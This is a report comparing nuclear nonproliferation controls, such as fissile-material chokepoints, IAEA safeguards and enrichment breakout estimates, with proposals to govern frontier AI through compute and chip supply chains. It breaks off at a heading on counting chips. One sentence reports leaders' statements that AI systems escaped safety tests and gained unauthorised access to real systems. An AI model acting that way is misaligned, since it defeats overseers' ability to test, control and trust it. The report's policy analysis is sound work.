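# Nuclear nonproliferation's layered controls as a model for governing AI scaling

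## What a bomb needs, what a frontier AI model needs, and why the two are compared

The nuclear nonproliferation regime is the set of treaties, inspections and export rules that states use to try to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. It developed piecemeal from the 1950s onwards. Since 2023, AI executives, diplomats and researchers have proposed borrowing from it to govern artificial intelligence, above all the training of "frontier" models, the largest and most capable of their day. They compare bombs with frontier models because both take expensive physical inputs to make, so whoever controls the supply of those inputs has some say over who can build either one.

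### What a bomb needs

A weapon programme needs fissile material, which can sustain an explosive nuclear chain reaction. In practice that is highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium, neither of which can be mined. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, an isotope that splits readily. Almost all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot sustain an explosive reaction. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Most power reactors use fuel enriched to 3 to 5 per cent, while weapon designers want around 90 per cent (the term "highly enriched" covers anything from 20 per cent up). The same machines can enrich uranium for either use. Today they are mostly gas centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that separate the slightly lighter uranium-235 from the uranium-238, and an enrichment plant runs thousands of them in series.

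Plutonium builds up in uranium fuel while a reactor runs, and a reprocessing plant then dissolves the spent fuel and separates the plutonium chemically. So a weapons programme needs either an enrichment plant or a reactor and a reprocessing plant. It also needs specialised materials and equipment, such as strong, light materials for centrifuge rotors, precision machine tools and fast electrical switches for the detonators. Much of this also has ordinary industrial uses. Finally, the programme needs a weapon design, people who understand explosives and metallurgy, and money on the scale of a state budget.

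Fissile material is the one item on that list that every bomb design needs. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI*, centre their account on the point that a country without access to the material cannot build the weapon, whatever else it has. They add that inspectors can find even tiny traces of it, which makes the work hard to hide. Fissile material is a chokepoint, meaning an input that a project cannot do without and that few suppliers can provide.

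Nuclear nonproliferation relies mainly on three institutions. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, recognises five nuclear-armed states and commits its other members not to acquire nuclear weapons, in exchange for promises about civilian technology and disarmament. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was founded in 1957, four years after US President Eisenhower proposed it in his "Atoms for Peace" speech. It promotes peaceful nuclear technology and applies safeguards, the accounting and inspections that check whether nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) is a group of exporting states that agree on common lists of nuclear-related goods and conditions for selling them.

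Opinions differ on the IAEA's record. Afina and Lewis call its safeguarding extraordinarily successful, with Iraq in the late 1980s as the exception, and say North Korea is the only case of discovered cheating that the agency did not help to reverse. Quartz focuses on the failures. North Korea quit the agency in 1994, and in 2019 Yukiya Amano, then its head, said the IAEA was struggling to keep up with inspections.

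### What a frontier model needs

To train a model, a developer runs huge amounts of text, images and computer code through a neural network and repeatedly adjusts the network's internal numbers to improve its predictions. The final numbers are the model weights, and the file that holds them is the trained model. Engineers measure the arithmetic used in training in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication.

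That arithmetic runs on AI chips, processors built for the purpose, which developers link by the thousand in data centres. The chips need electricity to run and to stay cool, and the whole installation needs capital. The other ingredients are harder to control: training data, algorithms (the methods that determine how much a model learns from a given amount of arithmetic), and a fairly small number of people who know how to make it all work.

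The case for governing the physical inputs rests on scaling. For more than a decade, developers have made models more capable in large part by using more compute, the computing power that goes into training or running a model. Researchers speak of "scaling laws" because performance rises by a roughly predictable amount with more compute and more data. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) reports that OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, took about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, while GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵, or ten thousand times as much.

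Another jump of that size would bring a single training run to 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which Belfield thought possible by 2030. The cluster of linked chips for that run would contain the equivalent of tens of millions of Nvidia H100s, the standard AI chip when Belfield wrote. It would draw 5 gigawatts, as much as a city of a million people, and require hundreds of billions of dollars of cumulative investment. This projected scale explains regulators' interest. No university, start-up or open-source group can raise such sums, so Belfield reckoned that international governance could concentrate on the five to ten biggest companies in the world.

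Compute is also useful to regulators because a developer knows the amount in advance. Governments would rather regulate dangerous abilities directly, but developers often learn what a model can do only after they have trained it, and sometimes only after they have released it. By then a thief may have copied the weights. Regulators have therefore used compute as a stand-in for risk. Belfield describes 10²⁶ FLOP, about five times what GPT-4 took, as the emerging threshold for extra scrutiny. A 2023 US executive order used that number, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

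Belfield also compares the number of suppliers. Each of the dual-use goods on the NSG's lists (goods with ordinary industrial uses that could also help a weapons programme) has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in making AI chips have between one and three. Belfield concludes that the AI supply chain is more concentrated than the one for fissile material. The figures do not fully support that conclusion because they cover equipment makers, not holders of enriched uranium or plutonium. They do suggest that enforcing export controls on chip-making would involve monitoring fewer firms.

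The proposals assume, as Belfield says, that compute will keep driving progress. If scaling laws failed, better algorithms cut the compute needed, or developers learned to spread one training run over many scattered sites, there would be much less reason to build institutions around chips. Nuclear planners never had to make a similar assumption, because the amount of plutonium in a bomb depends on physics and engineering that change slowly.

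### From an "IAEA for AI" to the Security Council

The comparison reached a wide public in May 2023, half a year after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, cited the IAEA as a precedent in testimony to the US Senate, as Röhrlich recounts in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*. On 22 May, he and two co-founders set out the idea in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), which uses "superintelligence" to mean AI far more capable than human-level AI.

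They wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA". Any project above a certain threshold of capability, or of resources such as compute, would answer to an international authority that could inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. They thought that tracking compute and energy use gave some hope that this could be done in practice. Companies could begin voluntarily, and individual countries could follow. Projects below the threshold would not need licences or audits. The three founders did not want to halt the work. They argued that stopping superintelligence would require something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might fail.

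Three weeks later António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, said he would favour an AI agency "inspired by" the IAEA, according to China Daily's *UN chief supports creation of AI watchdog body* (2023). Afina and Lewis wrote their rebuttal that same month. They argued that physical bottlenecks constrain bomb-making, whereas AI is general-purpose software that people across society are adopting, and that the growth of open-source AI makes it even harder to contain. They preferred the US Food and Drug Administration as a model for releasing products and the UN's climate science panel as a model for an international body.

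The two sides were partly talking about different things. OpenAI proposed to inspect a few very large projects, while Afina and Lewis were thinking of AI used by millions of people, though they acknowledge in passing that training can require heavy investment and supercomputers. They disagree about whether controlling training is worth much when its product is a file. Afina and Lewis also objected that there was no hard scientific evidence of catastrophic risk from AI, whereas Hiroshima had provided such evidence for the bomb. That objection is weaker now, because by September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries were stating that AI systems had recently escaped safety tests and gained unauthorised access to real systems. Such incidents fall well short of Hiroshima, but they are no longer hypothetical.

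Röhrlich, a historian of the IAEA, distrusts the tidy nuclear history both camps rely on. In her account, the shock of the atomic bombings did not simply persuade world leaders to stop proliferation. Several people who built the early nuclear order doubted that anyone could prevent the spread of the bomb, and it took them more than ten years after the war to set up the first international authority. She also questions the idea that nuclear technology, unlike AI, has a clear line between peaceful and dangerous uses. Most proliferation crises, she writes, were disputes about where that line ran.

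Other writers doubted that a single agency would emerge. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicted a "regime complex", in which several institutions have overlapping jobs and none is in charge of the others.

The IAEA comparison remained in use despite these objections, at least among those who had started it. Altman repeated it at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, as the Independent on Saturday reported in *OpenAI's Altman says world 'urgently' needs AI regulation* (2026). But in July the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, spoke against global control of AI in an interview published by RIA Novosti as *Гросси выступил против глобального контроля над искусственным интеллектом* (2026).

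On 22 September, leaders and ministers of those 21 countries, joined by the European Commission, asked UN members to consider a new international body that would set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds. Stanciuc notes in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026) that the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India did not sign the call.

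The next day Altman and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, appealed to the Security Council for common international standards. France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, told the same meeting that the world must regulate AI "just as with the atom back then". KSL's *Heads of artificial intelligence firms tell UN Security Council* reports that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, opposed any "new global governance structure". President Trump had already told the General Assembly that the United States "rejects" global regulation of AI, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026).

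Guterres tried again in November, asking states to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risk, with independent oversight. AFP, in The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026), called international regulation "little more than a pipe dream" while the United States and China compete for the lead. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reported that, the day after his appeal, Guterres named nuclear energy, aviation and medicine among the technologies people trust because governments held their makers to account.

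The first of these appeals, from OpenAI in 2023, was for an agency that would track compute and energy, much as the IAEA tracks uranium. According to press reports, the latest appeals, from autumn 2026, concern tests, standards and shared incident reports, and the proposed body would act on capability thresholds. The diplomats have kept the idea of an agency but largely left out the tracking of compute and energy.

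### What scholars have done with the comparison

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works from the small literature on what AI governance can learn from nuclear history. Hatz searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the open web for English-language articles, preprints and policy reports, then checked the reference lists of the works she selected. Each work had to be mainly about AI risks or governance and draw explicitly on the nuclear domain. She excluded works that mention the analogy without studying a nuclear case or theory, that make no recommendations for AI, or that only propose extending existing law to particular uses such as AI-enabled weapons.

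Hatz sorts the 43 by the problem they address. One set covers the early years of nuclear technology, when physicists knew a bomb was possible but nobody had built one, and examines what secrecy or early diplomacy achieved. Another, on security and strategy, adapts deterrence theory to rival AI powers and compares the control of advanced chips to the control of fissile material. A large group covers international institutions and agreements, and the IAEA is both its most common model and its most common target of criticism. The newest set covers domestic safety regulation and draws on the nuclear power industry, for instance on the principle that an operator must show in advance that certain risks stay below a fixed limit.

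Many scholars who compare the two technologies list their differences at length. AI is software with uses across the whole economy, it changes fast, private companies lead its development, and there is no agreement about how dangerous it is. Hatz's main finding is that these differences need not rule out the comparison, as critics often assume, because much of what scholars take from the nuclear case does not require the domains to match. They take concepts, such as the security dilemma, in which each side's precautions alarm the other. They also take warnings, and here the differences are useful, since learning that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI saves someone from trying it. Finally, they take boldness from the 1940s, when governments seriously discussed handing all dangerous nuclear work to an international authority. Those plans failed, but they set a precedent for proposals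 on that scale for AI.

The finding is somewhat persuasive, but the method of selection favours it. A search for works that set out to draw lessons from nuclear history will mostly find authors who found some, and will miss writers who considered the analogy and dropped it without publishing. Hatz also cites a warning in the literature that there has been only one nuclear age, so nobody can check which of its features mattered.

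To support the proposals for AI, the nuclear comparison has to do more than help people think. A government that wants to license chip exports or send inspectors into data centres needs controls that work, and each nuclear control works because of particular facts about the thing it guards. The comparison therefore has to be judged one control at a time, by asking whether each has an AI counterpart that would do the same job or depends on facts peculiar to fissile material.

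## Why fissile material is the decisive chokepoint

The idea of guarding fissile material, rather than secrets or budgets, dates from the first year after the war. In January 1946 the US State Department asked the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, three company executives and the head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power agency, how the world might control atomic energy. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), completed by March, rejected the two most popular answers.

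Secrecy was one possible control, but competent scientists around the world already knew the basic physics, and the bomb relied on the same industry that countries everywhere were building to raise their standard of living. The officials who forwarded the report estimated that if the United States released enough information for the United Nations to debate the plan, a country that would otherwise need five years to build a bomb might save as much as a year.

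The other was a treaty in which states promised not to make bombs and inspectors checked that they complied. But peaceful and military work are "interchangeable and interdependent" for much of their course, so a state could get most of the way to a bomb without visibly breaking its promise. The consultants also doubted that anyone could staff the inspectorate. A single large enrichment plant would need about 300 inspectors, and the work would be too dreary to attract good people.

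Barnard and colleagues grew more hopeful once they saw that the problem had boundaries. Uranium is the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction. Thorium, a somewhat more common metal, can be turned into bomb material, but only with uranium to start the process. If people could get atomic energy from clay or iron, control would be vastly harder. The group expected science to advance but not to overturn this fact, and they called such facts "firm anchor points" for a control system. They proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant. Governments never agreed to that, but later controls still focused on the material.

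### Designs and money as barriers

About 80 per cent of the Manhattan Project's money went on the plants that produced fissile material, and only 4 per cent went to Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs (Wellerstein, 2013, *The price of the Manhattan Project*). Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* lists $512 million for a single enrichment plant at Oak Ridge and $390 million for the plutonium works at Hanford, against $74 million for Los Alamos. Wellerstein suggests that the bomb was more a problem of industrial production than of science.

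It was still unclear how long a newcomer would need to design a weapon without access to secrets. To find out, the Livermore weapons laboratory in California ran the Nth Country Experiment, named after the unknown country that might be next to get the bomb. The National Security Archive (2025) has published newly declassified records of it. In spring 1964 Livermore assigned the design work to two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year.

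The physicists had to design a weapon with a "militarily significant" yield, large enough that a handful of such weapons would give a small country real influence in foreign affairs. They could use only published literature, plus unclassified computing and technical help. They communicated with the supervising committee in writing so that its members' facial expressions could not give anything away. Livermore expected the work to take a year, but it took about three. The physicists could have finished much sooner with a simpler design, which they passed over for one they found more interesting. James Frank, a veteran Livermore weapons designer, told them afterwards that their device would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order as Hiroshima.

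This is good evidence that a small group can design a bomb on paper, but weaker evidence that it can build one. Nobody built the device, and censors have blacked out the conclusions on how practicable it was. Frank also doubted that just any three physicists could have done it, since these three ranked in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. He thought stolen blueprints would convey some basic facts but not the understanding that engineers gain through practice. The need for know-how therefore slows a programme down, and governments have reason to keep designs classified. But three people solved the design problem in three years using library books, so design secrecy would be weak as the main barrier.

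The experiment's budget pointed to plutonium production as a stronger chokepoint. In an appendix on costs, C. R. Henry called it "the major expense" of the imaginary country's weapon. It would need a reactor and processing plants costing about $60 million, then $10 million a year for fuel and several hundred staff. Outsiders have some chance of noticing all of that. Money is a poor chokepoint because every government has some, and spending on a bomb looks like any other spending.

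### Two routes through a factory

Both routes to bomb material, enriching uranium and separating plutonium, need an industrial plant that runs for a long time.

A single centrifuge separates very little uranium, so a plant needs many. In *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs*, the physicist John Holdren measures enrichment in separative work units, which express the effort needed to separate heavy atoms from light ones. Starting from natural uranium, a kilogram of reactor fuel at 5 per cent takes about 7 units, and a kilogram of weapon-grade uranium takes about 200. A modern Western centrifuge, four metres tall, delivers about 50 units a year. Fuelling one large power reactor takes about 2,900 of these centrifuges running continuously.

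The plutonium route requires a reprocessing plant that can handle intensely radioactive fuel. Holdren considers reprocessing more demanding, more dangerous and harder to hide than enrichment. That is one reason recent worries about secret programmes have mostly concerned centrifuges.

### How much warning enrichment leaves

Most of the work of enriching uranium comes at the beginning. Of every 1,000 atoms in natural uranium, about 7 are uranium-235, and a plant raises that share by removing the other atoms. Removing 860 of them leaves 7 in 140, or 5 per cent. Removing another 105 brings the share to 20 per cent, and removing only about 27 more brings it to weapon grade.

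Real plants lose some uranium-235 in their waste, so published figures for enrichment effort differ a little from this simple count. Holdren calculates that enriching uranium to 5 per cent for reactor fuel takes 71 per cent of the work needed to reach 93 per cent. Enriching it to 20 per cent takes about 90 per cent of that work, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington research group.

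The figures for 60 per cent became practically important in 2021, when Iran began stockpiling uranium enriched to that level. Holdren estimates that 97 per cent of the enrichment work is already done at that point, while Goldston (2026), in *Iran's Stockpile of Highly Enriched Uranium*, puts it at 99 per cent. The estimates differ because Holdren assumes a slightly richer final product and a plant that wastes less uranium-235. Iran Watch's *Iran's Nuclear Timetable* gives a more cautious figure of "over 90%".

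A country that enriches uranium for power stations can therefore do most of a bomb-maker's work lawfully and under inspection. The higher the enrichment level, the less time others have to react if the country decides to build a bomb. Goldston calculates that a chain of 175 Iranian centrifuges, fed with uranium already enriched to 60 per cent, could produce enough weapon-grade material for one bomb every 25 days. Based on Holdren's figures, the same chain would need more than five years to produce that amount from natural uranium.

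These times cover only the material. Holdren cites estimates of between a month and a year for turning it into a weapon. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's tutorial *Nuclear 101* adds that such calculations matter only once a government has decided to build a bomb, and that governments are unlikely to plan around them. The calculations show how late a warning could come, but they don't measure how likely a state is to try.

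### Six tests of a decisive chokepoint

To compare fissile material with AI chips or anything else, we need to know which of its properties make it a chokepoint. No single source lists them all, so this report combines the six tests below from different sources. Countability, detectability and scarcity come from *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024), which uses them, under slightly different names, to explain why regulating computing power is feasible. The paper's remaining property is excludability, meaning that an owner can keep others from using a thing. This report leaves it out because any physical object under guard has it. Necessity, a stable threshold and separability come mainly from the 1946 consultants' reasoning about uranium.

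| Test | Question | Fissile material |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Does the project fail without it? | Yes |
| Scarcity | Can only a few produce it? | Yes, but less so since the gas centrifuge |
| Countability | Can an inspector measure how much there is? | Yes, with errors in large plants |
| Detectability | Can outsiders find it away from declared sites? | Sometimes |
| Stable threshold | Will a given amount mean the same in 30 years? | Largely |
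| Separability | Can an observer tell dangerous use from ordinary use? | Only in part |

Necessity is the criterion that fissile material most clearly meets. Barnard and colleagues hoped only that a control system based on uranium and thorium would stay valid for a decade or two. Eighty years later, nobody has made a nuclear weapon without uranium or material bred from it.

The small number of enrichment and reprocessing plants reflects what countries have chosen to build as well as what they are able to build. Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman (2014), in *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?*, found 18 civilian enrichment plants operating in 11 countries in 2012, and five commercial reprocessing plants. Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argued that the centrifuge had put production within reach of far more states. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), he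 counted 14 countries that had acquired centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources, and he thought many or most developing countries now had the resources to do the same. MIT News reported that he also found existing nonproliferation policies would not have stopped the past cases.

Enriching uranium for weapons can now take a far smaller plant than it did during the Second World War. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025) quotes Kemp's comparison of the wartime effort, which used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit, with a small centrifuge plant. The small plant could enrich enough uranium for a bomb a year, fit in a school cafeteria and run on one diesel generator, and it might cost as little as $20 million. Barnard and colleagues had thought that enrichment plants would probably always be huge and use a lot of power, though they warned that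 this was "not a law of nature". Kemp concludes that institutions built around technology may no longer be enough, and that policy should pay more attention to why states want the bomb. Even on his account, fissile material remains scarce because somebody still has to build and run the plant, but the barrier is lower than the Manhattan Project's budget suggests.

Fissile material is also easy to quantify. Inspectors can weigh it and measure its enrichment, and a kilogram in one country is the same as a kilogram in another. Sealed fuel rods are simple to count, but material is harder to track in plants that process it in bulk, because powder sticks to pipes and collects in corners. Kuperman and colleagues describe how the gap between the records and the actual stock can grow until workers dismantle the equipment and clean it out. An inspector who sees a shortfall cannot immediately tell whether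 the missing material is stuck in the plant or has been stolen.

Fissile material is harder to detect away from declared sites than its radioactivity might suggest. Sastry and colleagues note that radiation gives nuclear inspectors a tool that nobody has for chips, and that it helps at ports and borders. Plutonium is fairly easy to detect this way, but highly enriched uranium gives off much less penetrating radiation, and modest shielding can hide it from a border detector. Centrifuge plants are also hard to find because they can be small and draw little power. Kemp calls detecting a secret one enormously difficult. A stock of partly enriched uranium makes it harder still because, as Iran Watch points out, the secret plant can then be smaller.

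In June 2025, Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (Liechtenstein, 2026) reports that inspectors were due there on the day Israeli and American air strikes began, and had to cancel. They have never seen the plant. Since the strikes, the agency has also been unable to verify Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which it last calculated at about 440 kilograms.

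In a confidential report of November 2026, the IAEA called itself "increasingly concerned" about an underground enrichment plant in Iran, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The agency does not know the plant's exact location or whether it holds nuclear material, according to The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026). It lost the ability to monitor Iran's centrifuge manufacturing in February 2021, and Goldston considers it credible that Iran has one or more hidden chains of centrifuges. So the strong record of detection depends a good deal on access, which a government can withdraw.

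The threshold is steadier because physics determines how much plutonium sustains a chain reaction, and engineers cannot halve that amount every year. The official numbers depend on more than physics. The IAEA plans its inspections around a "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material at which the possibility of making a bomb cannot be ruled out. For plutonium the IAEA uses 8 kilograms, while the US Department of Energy uses 4 (Moore, 2025, *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*). Adopting the lower figure would mean inspecting plutonium about twice as often on a budget that is already short, which is partly why the IAEA has kept its values since 1980.

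A similar argument concerns the 20 per cent enrichment line, below which regulators treat uranium as unsuitable for weapons. Several designers of small reactors want fuel enriched to between 10 and 20 per cent. In June 2024 Kemp and four other scientists argued in *Science* that such fuel can be used directly in a weapon (Union of Concerned Scientists, *Analysis Published in Science Finds High Assay Low-Enriched Uranium Fuel*, 2024). The American Nuclear Society (2024), a professional body, raised concerns about the article in an open letter to the journal.

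The US nuclear security agency then planned to ask the National Academies to study the risk, according to IPFM's *NNSA to ask for risk assessment of weapons usability* (2025), a note from a group of independent nuclear experts. Holdren calls a bomb made from uranium enriched to 20 per cent theoretically possible but hardly practical, because it would need so much uranium. The dispute is about whether officials originally drew the line in the right place. The physics has not changed, so a corrected line could also last for decades.

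Fissile material does worst on separability, because the same centrifuges can enrich uranium for reactors or bombs, and a bomb needs far fewer of them. Before the strikes, Iran's 20,000 or more centrifuges could not have kept its one power reactor fueled, yet Holdren estimates they could in theory have enriched enough uranium for at least six bombs a year. The 2,900 modern centrifuges that supply a single large reactor could enrich enough uranium for 15 to 30 bombs a year. Plutonium does no better, since the Stockholm research institute SIPRI counts even the plutonium in ordinary spent fuel as usable in weapons, and says every state with a civil nuclear industry has some capability to produce weapon material.

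The 1946 consultants put some hope in "denaturing", which meant adding a substance to fissile material that would spoil it for bombs but leave it usable as fuel. They admitted that a skilled team could remove the substance. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (State Department, 1946) records that within two weeks of publication the public was asking how much safety denaturing offered, and that the government had to call together Manhattan Project scientists to review it. The consultants also expected the line between safe and dangerous activities to shift.

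This is why the consultants wanted to forbid national enrichment altogether. If no country may run an enrichment plant, an inspector who finds one need not guess what it is for. States instead kept their own plants and let inspectors in, an arrangement close to the one the consultants had called hopeless. It has worked better than they feared. President Kennedy warned in 1963 of a world with 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s, and there are nine today. But inspectors still have to judge a plant's purpose from indirect signs, such as an enrichment level that no power station needs, and Iran reached 60 per cent while under inspection.

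## Chips as the counterpart: scarce, countable, hard to detect

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose that governments guard AI chips much as they guard uranium. Under what they call "compute security", states would reliably know where high-end chips are and would stop smugglers from supplying terrorist groups and small pariah states. Officials would monitor shipments, track inventories and use chips that can report their own location. They do not expect these measures to hold back a great power. For that they rely on deterrence, in which each superpower threatens to sabotage any rival AI project that looks like a bid for dominance.

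Sastry and colleagues had set out the comparison step by step a year earlier. Mines and mills turn uranium ore into a concentrate called yellowcake, and enrichment turns that into low- or highly enriched uranium. Similarly, factories turn raw materials into chips, and training on those chips produces a model below or above some level of capability. Both chains are long and expensive, and outsiders could monitor them.

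Whether nuclear-style controls could work on chips depends first on how few companies can make them, how well an inspector could count them, and how easily someone could hide them.

### Who can make an AI chip

Making an advanced AI chip takes several steps, and a few companies dominate each one. A design firm, usually Nvidia, draws up the circuits. Sastry and colleagues put Nvidia's share of the market for data-centre GPUs, the most common kind of AI chip, at more than 90 per cent. Google and Amazon also design AI chips for their own data centres, so Nvidia's share of all AI chips is lower.

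Another company then manufactures the design. In 2020 TSMC of Taiwan had about 90 per cent of contract manufacturing for chips of 10 nanometres and below, and Samsung of South Korea had the rest. The nanometre figure identifies a generation of manufacturing technology, with smaller numbers for newer generations. It no longer matches the size of anything on the chip.

TSMC needs machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest patterns. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes them, and developing them took decades and billions of dollars. An AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside it and feed it data quickly. Outside China, three companies make nearly all of this memory: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States.

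Some of these market shares are several years old, but newcomers cannot add supply quickly. Belfield estimates that the supply chain took decades and trillions of dollars to build. The companies at its bottlenecks are all in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, so a small group of friendly governments could control them. These governments would not need to control every step, because if a chip cannot be made without one company's machines, the government that licenses those machines has some control over the chip.

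### How far to trust the supplier count

Belfield's comparison of 6 to 59 makers for each NSG dual-use good with one to three for many steps of chip-making is weakly supported. The nuclear range comes from *Nuclear Safeguards, Security, and Nonproliferation* (Doyle, 2019). Sastry and colleagues also use it, but neither they nor Belfield explain who counts as a maker. Belfield also strengthened an earlier claim about chips. Sastry and colleagues, including Belfield, wrote that "some" steps have only a single company, but Belfield later wrote that "many" do. ASML's monopoly is well established, but the suppliers listed above fit "some" better than "many".

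King's College London's *Commercial producers of NSG controlled dual-use goods* (2016) lists manufacturers of some of these goods in countries outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG). A buyer refused by NSG members can therefore sometimes turn to a manufacturer whose government never agreed to the group's rules.

Weise and Hund (2015), in *The Power of Integrators, Financiers, and Insurers to Reduce Proliferation Risks*, put the number of American manufacturers of controlled dual-use goods at about 3,000. Their total includes goods on two similar lists, one for missile technology and one for chemical and biological weapons. Because it covers many goods, it does not contradict a range of 6 to 59 for each, but it gives a better idea of the work involved in enforcement. The firms are so numerous and varied that officials struggle to reach them, and many do not consider themselves part of the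 nuclear supply chain, whereas TSMC already knows that it makes AI chips.

Belfield is therefore probably right that chip-making is more concentrated, although the numbers are uncertain. The advantage shrinks if we compare chip factories with the plants that produce fissile material, since the world had only 18 civilian enrichment plants in 2012.

### China's own chips

None of the suppliers above is Chinese. China is building its own supply chain because US export controls cut it off from the best chips and chipmaking machines. Its leading AI chip designer is Huawei. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026), an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that Huawei will produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia.

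A more detailed study by Epoch AI identifies memory as Huawei's main constraint for now. Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, and Epoch expects the gap to narrow to 11 times by 2028 as Chinese production grows. Meanwhile, Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory should widen from nearly 3 times to 9 times. Multiplied together, these gaps give Nvidia an overall lead of about 200 times in 2026 and 100 times in 2028. Both are much larger than the estimate of 25 times, perhaps because that estimate includes chips that Huawei builds with foreign memory.

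Smuggling would help Huawei but would not close the gap with Nvidia. Epoch calculates that if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, it would still produce only about 11 per cent as much as Nvidia. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* says Huawei could raise production a hundredfold by 2027 and still not reach half of Nvidia's output. It also estimates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give the country more computing power than it could make domestically until 2028 or 2029.

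*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images and public documents to study a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centres in China. The site can supply up to 286 megawatts to AI equipment, but it has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Cottier and Bye expect it to stay far behind until at least 2028. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei's chips are slower than Nvidia's and use power less efficiently.

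Huawei has nevertheless brought forward its next generation of Ascend AI chips by several quarters, according to Shilov (2026) in *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap*. It is also compensating for weaker chips by using more of them, in clusters that link 15,488 chips by optical networking.

Some Chinese developers may already be training large models on domestic chips. The Chinese company Meituan claims to have trained a model with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) on 50,000 domestic chips. Cunningham's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that is technically plausible, and also asks whether the Chinese AI lab DeepSeek used Huawei hardware to train V4, the model it previewed in April 2026. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for training, when they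 can get them, for at least the next few years, because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented. They can still train on Chinese chips at a higher cost.

### What the spread of centrifuges suggests

Enrichment was once scarce too. By 1976 British officials knew that Pakistan was buying dual-use goods that no export rule covered, but exporting states took several years to coordinate controls on particular items. Kemp later counted 14 countries that had acquired centrifuges with minimal resources. If a poor country could get around the suppliers of centrifuge parts, China should eventually be able to get around chip suppliers.

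A centrifuge programme differs in having a fixed goal, which old machines can reach. The owners of the small plant Kemp described would not care that European plants were far more efficient. But a chip-maker that wants to compete at the frontier has to catch up with suppliers who improve every year, and it needs machines that took billions of dollars to develop.

The chip chokepoint should therefore last longer than the centrifuge one did if governments mainly want to control whoever has the most computing power. If they worry instead about anyone reaching a fixed level of capability, Huawei's position looks more like that of a centrifuge programme, because enough slower chips can complete the same training run if given enough time.

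A new process could also get around the difficult steps. Laser enrichment had looked like a commercial failure for decades, and few people took notice when General Electric bought the rights to one version in 2006, as Acton recalls in *On the Regulation of Dual-Use Nuclear Technology*. Huawei, which is limited to 5-to-7-nanometre-class manufacturing, is betting on a method of stacking circuits vertically, called LogicFolding. Epoch AI does not expect Huawei's Ascend chips to use it until 2030.

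China's chip exports matter more than its total chip production for the plan Hendrycks and colleagues propose. A terrorist group or pariah state cannot build a chip industry, but it could buy chips from a supplier that ignores Western rules. So far Huawei has little to sell abroad, and it has shelved its global rollout of AI chips because Chinese demand exceeds supply (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). Once production catches up with demand, buyers Nvidia is barred from serving could buy from Huawei instead.

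Ansari (2026) warns in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that controls built into chips depend on manufacturing staying concentrated, and that governments have less and less time to introduce them. Some of the most useful controls for a treaty, such as a tamper-resistant meter on each chip, would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough, and manufacturing may no longer be concentrated by then.

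### Counting chips

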